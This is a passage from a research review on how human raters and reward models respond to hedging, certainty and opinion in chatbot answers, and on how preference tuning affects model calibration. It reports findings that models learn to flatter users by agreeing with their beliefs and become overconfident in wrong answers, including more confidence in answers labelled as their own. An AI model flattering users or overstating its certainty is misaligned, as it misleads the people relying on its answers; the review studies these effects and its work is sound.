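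Hosking and colleagues also compared Command 52B with Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Cohere had tuned Command on preference scores too, so the comparison can't show the effect of preference training as a whole, but it does show that a model can get good ratings while sounding less assertive.

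### Which features predict the raters' choices

Researchers can test many properties to see which predict the answer raters prefer, rather than choosing one property in advance. In an early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or more authoritative. A logistic regression on all 23 features predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

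No single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though authoritativeness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. This is consistent with the finding that boosters don't help an answer win, since an answer can sound authoritative without them. But the instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and added that they "may not adequately express nuance". The feature therefore covers both tone and missing qualifications, and a regression can't separate the two.

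Sharma and colleagues could only test features they had listed in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the features from the data, in four steps.

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ.
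2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in words what separates the answers. Another model uses only that description to label 300 more pairs. If its labels don't match the feature's values well enough, the researchers discard the feature.
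4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choice, allowing for the difference in length between the answers.

The result is how much an answer's win rate changes when it has more of the feature than its rival, rather than less. A 14-point drop means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and its rival about 57%.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including the five described here. In LMArena, members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers. The Reddit data uses upvotes on human-written comments. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Community Alignment offers model-written answers meant to reflect diverse values. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots about their values and about controversial topics. The features below are the ones most closely related to certainty and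 opinion.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 |
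| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the reader's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |

Most of the rows on uncertainty point in the same direction as Zhou and colleagues' findings, and they cover much more varied requests than questions about capital cities. But Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the table mainly covers advice, creative requests and opinions. It can't show how raters treat a hedge on a checkable fact.

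The features also explain some datasets much better than others. They achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but 30% on HH-RLHF, so the 32 features missed most of what the reward model had learned about the HH-RLHF raters.

### Opinions on contested topics

PRISM has the most direct evidence on opinions. Its raters seem to have preferred answers that engage with the topic without taking a side too firmly. Answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, those that declined to give any view lost 14, and those with a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language gained 9.

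Two PRISM features with almost interchangeable descriptions had opposite results. One, which Movva and colleagues' method describes as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, gained 5 points. The other, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, lost 8. At least one description must therefore leave out whatever the raters were responding to. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point for reading the examples.

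The loss for definitive opinions has at least two possible causes. Raters may dislike evaluations presented as settled, or they may dislike opinions that differ from their own. The second cause is plausible because Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user predicts raters' choices. If a chatbot states flatly that a tram line was a good investment, raters who agree may be pleased and those who disagree annoyed. An average over both groups can't show whether adding "in my view" would have helped.

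In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied a different method to PRISM, counting specific phrases in 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants had rated from 1 to 100. Up to four models had answered each participant's opening message, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt. They also controlled for which model wrote each answer, which matters because a weak model may both hedge more and give worse answers.

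Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. An answer with one standard deviation more refusal and disclaimer phrases scored 2.14 points lower. For caution phrases, the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The word list explains much of the apparent conflict between the result for caution phrases and the penalties for uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset. It contains safety language such as "risk", "harmful", "consult a" and "it is important to note", but no ordinary hedges such as "maybe" or "probably". Chen and colleagues found that participants were indifferent to safety caveats, but the result does not show how they felt about expressions of doubt. The list of refusal phrases includes "as an AI" and statements that the model has no personal opinions or beliefs.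 The lower ratings for these phrases fit the 14-point loss for withholding a view. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, perhaps because participants were readier to accept such replies there.

Another of Chen and colleagues' word lists is closer to opinion markers. It contains phrases that attribute views or point to disagreement, such as "critics", "some people argue", "opinions vary" and "subjective". Participants appear to have noticed these phrases, since they gave their chosen answers more credit for covering several viewpoints when the phrases were more common. Yet in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the phrases made a difference of only 0.01 points. Tuning a model on such ratings would therefore do little to make phrases like "critics argue" more or less common.

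Neither analysis isolates the effect of "in my view". The closest feature in PRISM is using the first person and sharing personal experiences or opinions, which gained 2 points. That feature combines stating an opinion with labelling it as one. A study could separate the two by showing raters the same verdict with and without the label and recording whether they agree with the verdict.

### Doubt or evasion?

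Several of the large penalties for uncertainty in Movva and colleagues' results come from features that don't separate hedged answers from non-answers. The HH-RLHF feature covers answers that express uncertainty "or" deflect, and the PRISM feature covers uncertainty "instead of" an answer. "It probably cost about €400 million" and "I'm not sure, you should ask the city" both express uncertainty, but only the first gives an estimate. Raters could like the first kind of answer and dislike the second, and their ratings could still show a large average penalty for uncertainty.

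Refusing a request carried a 31-point penalty in LMArena. As a rough calculation, suppose that deflecting carried the same penalty in HH-RLHF, while hedging a real answer carried none. A feature in which 45% of the cases were deflections would then lose 0.45 × 31, or about 14 points, which is the whole observed penalty.

Some of the other features support this reading. In Community Alignment, responses lost nothing for giving an answer that depended on the reader's circumstances, which is still an answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a definitive answer gained 9 points over "hedging or refusing", but tentative language on its own also gained 3 points. That smaller gain is too small to rely on, since only seven of the 16 features in that dataset passed the researchers' test for statistical significance.

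Other features point the opposite way. HH-RLHF has a separate feature for giving apologies, refusals or pleasantries in place of substance, and its penalty was only 3 points, far less than that of the feature that includes uncertainty. If raters were penalizing only non-answers, it should have been at least as large. But some HH-RLHF raters were judging harmlessness and wanted the model to refuse, which would pull the average penalty towards zero. The Reddit result is harder to dismiss. Unhelpful refusals should be rarer there, because people who have no answer can choose not to comment, yet unqualified answers still gained 8 points. Even this could reflect expertise, if commenters who know the subject write more definitively.

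Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, so their results are less likely to confuse hedged answers with non-answers, although "I'm not sure" can introduce a guess or replace one. They found a small penalty for hedging. The evidence suggests that raters mildly dislike hedged answers but strongly dislike non-answers, which mostly account for the double-digit figures.

Which of these the raters meant may matter less for training because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it. In their example, from Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggest that raters rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant. A typical losing answer brought up sustainability when the user had asked for help with an outfit for a formal event. Hostility to the environment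 is an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. But a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. Similarly, a reward model trained on data where "I'm not sure" appears mostly in evasive answers could learn to mark it down in useful ones.

It is still unclear whether reward models generalise like this. The OpenAssistant model's low score for hedged openings may be an example, but those replies also contained no answer, so a reward model that had correctly learned to penalise deflection might have scored them just as low.

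### Designs that could separate them

The cleanest test would change only the hedge. Raters or a reward model would compare "The line cost €410 million" with "The line probably cost €410 million", and the rest of the answer would be identical. Including both right and wrong figures would show whether hedges lower ratings in general or only when they are unnecessary. Adding a third version that declines to answer would show the effect of evasion separately. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers experimentally, but their instructions let the model rewrite everything else.

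Researchers can also use existing data more carefully. To test whether LMArena users' preference for sexual content was really a dislike of refusals, Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer refused, 8.8% of the data, and the preference remained. Applying the same filter to the uncertainty features would show how much of the penalty remains when neither answer refuses. Comparing two answers from the same model, as Chen and colleagues did for later turns, removes differences in quality between models, although one answer can still be better than the other.

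No amount of filtering can show how a particular answer would have fared without its hedge. Models tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged answers may also be vaguer, thinner or wrong in ways that no word list or embedding captures. Correlations also can't show whether a rater disliked the word "probably" or never noticed it. That difference matters to a developer considering training raters to be more tolerant of doubt, because the training could only change the choices of raters who noticed the word.

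Changing the labels gives causal evidence about the reward model, though not about the raters. Movva and colleagues took LMArena pairs in which one answer refused an unsafe request and the other complied, and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels. They then trained one reward model on the original data and others on the altered data. On the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts. The original labels had therefore caused much of the reward model's bias against refusals. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping labels to reduce the bias against hedges too, but warn that this could introduce new, unidentified biases. If hedging and evasion are as closely linked as they appear, reversing the labels on "uncertain" answers could also teach a model to deflect.

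### When the judge is a language model

Some language models that replace human raters mark down correct hedged answers because they are instructed to. Under the honesty rubric derived from UltraFeedback, a general hedge lowers a right answer's score by one point and raises an entirely wrong answer's score by one, so its effect depends on whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that mistakes most wrong answers for right ones will penalize hedges on both.

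The datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed include the preference mixture for Tulu 3, which uses a language model as judge. None of its 19 reliable features describes hedging. The closest is making statements about being an AI and about its capabilities or limitations, and responses that did this lost 20 points. Responses that asked for clarification when information was missing gained 4 points, so the judge did not mark down every admission of not knowing enough.

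The absence of a hedging feature is weak evidence that the judge is neutral. The autoencoder has only 32 features to summarise every difference between two answers, so it will favour large differences such as format, fluency and topic. A single "probably" barely changes an answer's embedding, so the method could miss a judge that consistently penalises it.

One practical advantage of a model judge over a crowd of raters is that developers can change its instructions. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Before each conversation, they inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers even if these contradicted the user's own views. When the preference model then chose the best of several candidate answers, its choices were more truthful than without the added exchange. The experiment tested flattery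 rather than hedging, but a developer could run the same comparison with an instruction to judge whether the doubt an answer expresses fits the evidence.

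## Calibration before and after preference training

In theory, preference training can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. If that also happens with factual answers, a tuned model should be more confident than its base model without being right more often. Researchers test this by asking both versions the same questions and comparing each version's confidence with its accuracy. Both versions had the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining data can't explain a change in calibration.

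Besides preference training, many other things can change a model's measured calibration, including supervised tuning. Prompt and response formats also differ. A base model continues a page of questions and answers, while a chatbot may open with "Certainly", so the probability of its first word has little to do with its answer. When researchers estimate confidence by asking a question repeatedly, a lower sampling temperature makes the model repeat answers more often and so appear more confident. Changes in accuracy also affect calibration. If a model stays 60% confident while its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.10.

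### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues mainly studied base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but they also briefly tested a chatbot trained with RLHF. The chatbot looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its log probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that temperature adjustment could not fix.

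OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two plots based on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The two generally matched for the base model, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. Post-training is the collective name for the later training stages, so the plots can't isolate the effect of preference training. RLHF also brought large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so the tuned model did not become less truthful across the board.

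In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked tuned models how sure they were. They compared this verbalised confidence with sampled confidence, which is how often the most common answer came up when they asked each question ten times. The table gives the ECE for sampled confidence, followed by the ECE for verbalised confidence when the model gave one guess and a percentage.

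| Model | TriviaQA (general trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

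Verbalised confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped more, and cut ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ to 0.065. A lower ECE did not always make confidence more useful. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's verbalised percentages separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than its sampled confidence did.

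The table compares two measures of confidence in tuned models, so it can't show that tuning improved verbalised confidence. Tian and colleagues made only one before-and-after comparison, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities.

### Separating the tuning from the chat format

A chatbot normally receives its input in a *chat template*, which marks what the user wrote and what the model wrote. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only with the template, so the format might have caused some of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the template from that of tuning by testing six open-weight models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the base model's plain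 prompt, and the tuned model with its template. The study measured confidence as the token probability of the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
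| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B's final calibration error is about what a model would get if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer and was right 58% of the time. Lost knowledge can't explain the higher calibration errors, because accuracy rose.

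On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027, so tuning caused about five-sixths of the increase. The split varied widely between models. The template added slightly more than tuning in Llama 3.1 70B but almost nothing in Qwen3 4B.

### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly about their confidence. They proposed each of the four options as the answer, one at a time, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The model replied with a percentage or chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The proposed answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

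| Model | ECE of percentages: base / own answer / user's answer | ECE of phrases: base / own answer / user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 / 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.44 / 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 / 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.45 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 / 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.54 / 0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 / 0.68 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.46 / 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.28 |
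| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 / 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.27 |

All six models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The researchers call this *ownership bias*. A tendency to flatter the user would have had the opposite effect. The bias also appeared in a third measure, the probability the models gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers also found it in school mathematics, TruthfulQA and questions without answer options, though some of the gaps were too small to be reliable. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, had the same bias on MMLU, where its ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for its "own" answers, depending on the measure.

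In the multiple-choice test, three of every four answers presented as the model's own were wrong options that the researchers had put in its turn, including many that the model would not have chosen. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". The experiment shows that the label on an answer affects confidence, but it can't separate the effect of position from that of the word "your".

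Presenting the answer as the user's is an easy remedy because it needs no retraining. With phrases, the average ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. Much of that improvement came from generally lower confidence, which helps when three-quarters of the proposed answers are wrong. The models' confidence in the four options still added up to well over 100%.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, gives a stricter test. Only one option in four is right, so a model that said "25%" every time would score

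0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19.

When the answer was presented as the user's, the six models did hardly better than that, averaging 0.18 when choosing phrases. The two Qwen models scored about 0.06, so they distinguished right options from wrong ones well, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.35. The base models averaged 0.29 for phrases and 0.34 for percentages. The common finding that base models are well calibrated therefore applies to their token probabilities but not to their stated confidence.

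### Which training stage does the damage

A few projects publish the checkpoints needed to compare the training stages. *Tulu 3* has public checkpoints after supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second model family built with the same three stages.

In an early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B on different datasets and tested its calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Supervised tuning worsened calibration on all three, and model-written training data worsened it further. RLHF then left calibration roughly unchanged.

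Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, based on a theory of why base models are calibrated. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its score at predicting text. This change is easy to learn, so training should already have made it. Supervised tuning uses the same kind of score, so it should preserve calibration. DPO and reinforcement learning use different scores, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

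To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version after supervised tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated.

The two studies may be compatible. The theory predicts calibration only on material similar to the training data, so a model tuned on another model's answers could match those answers well and still be overconfident on an exam. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, supervised tuning had already harmed calibration, so RLHF had less left to damage. Also, one study measured the probability of a single next token, while the other measured agreement among whole answers.

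In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a model built on Llama 3.1 8B from its base version through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They found that supervised tuning narrowed the range of answers the model treated as likely. Preference training then widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives, including when the top answer was wrong.

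Their main comparison covers five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 trivia questions. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning, and ECE rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose. The drop in accuracy could account for at most about 0.11 of the increase in ECE, which was at least 0.24 in every pair.

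A bigger concern is how Huang and colleagues measured confidence. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If four predictable tokens each have a probability of nearly 100% and the name that matters, a single token, has 50%, the answer scores about 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. A chatbot that replies in full sentences could therefore score higher than a base model that gives only the name, even if both give the name the same probability.

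A separate test of the chat template suggests that format does matter here.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to tuning, because the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models even with a plain prompt. But by subtraction, only 51% of the extra errors in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama appeared with the plain prompt. The rest appeared only with the template. The ratios are also unstable because the base models made so few confident errors. Qwen3 8B's ratio is 10 in this test and 35 in the main comparison.

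### Same data, different objectives

Checkpoints differ in training data as well as method. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used three methods to train copies of Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same data. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". Besides ECE, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence scores were random.

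| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised tuning nearly eliminated the error. DPO and reinforcement learning reduced it a little, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, but DPO made confidence slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence of what can repair calibration than of what first damaged it. The training data also covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of the model judging its own answers, which ordinary supervised tuning lacks.

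Studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers harms calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3 8B during this kind of training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also found substantially worse calibration on subjects outside the training data. By contrast, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1, gave better calibrated verbal estimates of their confidence than comparable instruction-tuned models. In that study, supervised tuning on reasoning examples harmed calibration on factual questions, and reinforcement learning partly reversed the harm.

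Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers measure confidence at different times. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods. Before the model began to reason, the version trained with reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. Its confidence therefore tended to be higher on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was a better predictor than the starting model's. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the supervised version's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

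These studies provide good evidence that tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities, but weaker evidence that preference training is the main cause. The clearest evidence that DPO harms calibration comes from one Mistral lineage, and supervised tuning can also harm it.

### Distorted or lost?

Kadavath and colleagues' temperature fix suggests that tuning distorts a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The formula for the tuned model shows when this would be true. Suppose a base model gives 70% to one of two answers (odds of 2.33), and 53% of raters prefer that answer. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by (0.53/0.47)^10, or about 3.3, raising the probability to about 89%. A temperature of 2.5 raises the new odds to the power 1/2.5, which brings the probability back to about 70%.

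Rescaling with a single temperature repairs calibration if raters' preferences follow the base model's odds in the same way on every question. If raters favour a wrong answer because it sounds familiar, training raises that answer's probability too. A single temperature can't undo this, because it adjusts every 89% probability in the same way and never changes which answer ranks first.

In practice, how much calibration a single temperature restores varies. For ChatGPT, Tian and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of sampled confidence by about 30% on each of their three tests, much less than the near-complete repair in 2022. It helped verbalised percentages more, reducing their error on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) lets the temperature vary from token to token. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers calibration from the tuned model's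 internal activity, using the base model as a guide.

AUROC is a better test of whether information survives, because rescaling the confidence of every answer by the same rule can't improve their ranking. Xie and colleagues found averages of 0.75 to 0.81 for five tuned models, so the models' probabilities still carried a good deal of information about which answers were right. Huang and colleagues found much less when they sampled answers repeatedly and measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning. By this measure, AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, barely better than guessing. But their sampling discarded the least likely tokens once the others accounted for 90% of the probability. This can exclude a rival answer with an 8% chance, so the sampling may have hidden some of the doubt still present in the probabilities.

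Developers can use the recovered probabilities to decide when a model should look up an answer. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up a trivia question only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the recalibrated model, looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them. The original model's lookup rate was harder to control because its confidence clustered near 0% and 100%. Moving the threshold from 10% to 90% raised the rate only from 25% to 31%.

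A person reading the chatbot's answer doesn't see this correction, because the sentence "The tram line opened in 2021" is the same whether the probability behind it is 89% or a corrected 70%. Applying the temperature while the model writes may change the year, but it doesn't add "probably", which fits the temperature test by Zhou and colleagues. To help the reader, a developer would have to show the corrected number as a percentage, use it to add a hedge, or use it to decide whether to check the answer first.

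None of these before-and-after comparisons tested evaluative statements, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether similar overconfidence occurs in subjective tasks.

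## Counting hedges and stance markers in human and model text

To compare how certain tuned models and people sound, researchers count hedges and other stance markers in their writing, using methods that linguists developed for human text long before chatbots existed. Overconfident probabilities don't prove that a tuned model sounds surer than people, because readers see only its words.

### How linguists classify stance

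George Lakoff made "hedge" a linguistic term in the early 1970s, in work on categories. He used it for phrases that make a category's boundary less precise, such as "sort of" in "a penguin is sort of a bird", and for phrases that make it more precise, such as "strictly speaking". Linguists later applied the term to a writer's commitment to a claim, but their word lists still include hedges in the older sense. One common list includes "about" and "roughly", which mark a figure as approximate even if the writer has no doubt about it.

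Ken Hyland's 2005 scheme covers *stance* more broadly, meaning how firmly writers commit to a claim and how visible they are in the text (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026). It divides stance into hedges, boosters, attitude markers such as "unfortunately", and self-mentions such as "we" or "my".

This scheme has no separate category for opinion markers. Hyland's list of hedges includes "in my view" and "in my opinion", so a hedge count, like a count of "I think", doesn't distinguish uncertainty from opinion. Counting attitude markers doesn't solve this, because a marker like "unfortunately" in "Unfortunately, the line was expensive" expresses an evaluation without presenting it as anyone's opinion.

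Douglas Biber approached stance through *register*, a variety of language tied to a situation, such as conversation or legal writing. In 1988 he measured 67 features in many kinds of text and grouped those that vary together into six dimensions. The first runs from "involved" text, such as conversation, to "informational" text, such as an official report. Hedges, intensifiers and first-person pronouns are all more common in involved text. A text can therefore lose both hedges and intensifiers because it has become more like a report, even if its writer's certainty hasn't changed.

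Some languages require speakers to show how they know something. Alexandra Aikhenvald, who surveyed these languages, estimated that they make up about a quarter of the world's total. Turkish marks this in the past tense. "Tramvay geldi" means that the tram came and the speaker knows it directly, while "tramvay gelmiş" means that the speaker heard or inferred it. In English, naming the source is optional, so a plain statement doesn't show how the speaker knows.

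### What a normal rate looks like

A model's hedge count means little without a human count from the same kind of text. The table below gives markers per 1,000 words. The figures for research articles come from Hyland's 2005 study of 240 papers in eight disciplines. Kosch and colleagues counted markers in the full text of papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

The row for quiz chats is a rough estimate from an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People hedged about 40% more often per word than the models, and the gap between people and Claude was about 6 hedges per 1,000 words. This implies about 15 hedges per 1,000 words for Claude and 21 for people.

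| Kind of human text | Hedges | Boosters | Self-mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing research articles | 20.0 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Philosophy research articles | 18.5 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Mechanical engineering research articles | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| CHI papers, 2021–2023 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 17.7 |
| Persuasive quiz chats | About 21 | No comparable count | No count |

A chatbot with 12 hedges per 1,000 words would be more cautious than a typical engineering paper and blunter than a typical philosophy paper.

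Hedging rates within one register can be very stable. The typical CHI paper had 9.8 hedges per 1,000 words in 1982 and 10.0 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues found almost no change in hedges between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the first period in which authors could use widely available AI writing tools. Boosters rose by 16% and self-mentions fell by 13%, each marker's largest three-year shift in the conference's history. The conference also grew rapidly and turned towards AI as a subject in those years, so the tools may not be the cause.

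*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives more direct evidence that writers are less present in text written or edited with a language model. Essays that people wrote with a model had 50% fewer pronouns than essays they wrote alone. Even when asked to make minimal edits to drafts, models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. Human revisers usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. The counts include "it" and "they" as well as "I", so they show a move towards impersonal prose but don't measure the loss of phrases like "in my view".

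### Coding a paragraph by hand

Most of these counts come from programs that look for words on a list. This invented paragraph of 50 words shows how such a program can go wrong:

> Passengers may take bicycles on trams after seven. The line has probably reduced traffic, and it may have cut noise. "It will certainly ruin us," one shopkeeper told the council. It is not certain that the roadworks closed any shops. In our view, the line was clearly a good investment.

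Suppose the program uses Hyland's list of hedges and a short list of boosters containing "certain", "certainly" and "clearly".

| Words in the paragraph | Program's label | Label by hand |
|---|---|---|
| "may take bicycles" | Hedge | None, because it gives permission |
| "probably" | Hedge | Hedge |
| "may have cut noise" | Hedge | Hedge |
| "certainly" | Booster | None for the writer, because the shopkeeper said it |
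| "not certain" | Booster | Hedge |
| "In our view" | Hedge | Opinion marker |
| "clearly" | Booster | Booster |

The program finds four hedges and three boosters, or 80 and 60 per 1,000 words. Coding by hand gives three hedges, one booster and one opinion marker, or 60, 20 and 20 per 1,000. The paragraph has unusually many markers, so these rates are far above normal. The program's hedge count includes two phrases that don't express doubt and misses one that does, so the total is only one too high. Its booster count is three times the hand count.

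Such errors probably affect human and model text unequally, which makes them matter more. News reports contain more quotations than chatbot answers, and advice contains more permissions and recommendations than fiction does. "Should" is on Hyland's list, so each time a chatbot tells users what they should do, the word is counted as a hedge.

Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that their lists record a word's presence rather than its function. For example, they found that "tapestry", a supposed sign of AI writing, spiked in CHI papers in 1995 because researchers were writing about a computer system of that name.

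### Agreement on what is evaluative

No word list can find every evaluative statement. A search for "good" would find "The line was a good investment" but miss "The line has no passengers after nine", which may be a criticism even though it contains no evaluative word. Researchers therefore need people or models to read the sentences. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tested how well such readers agree.

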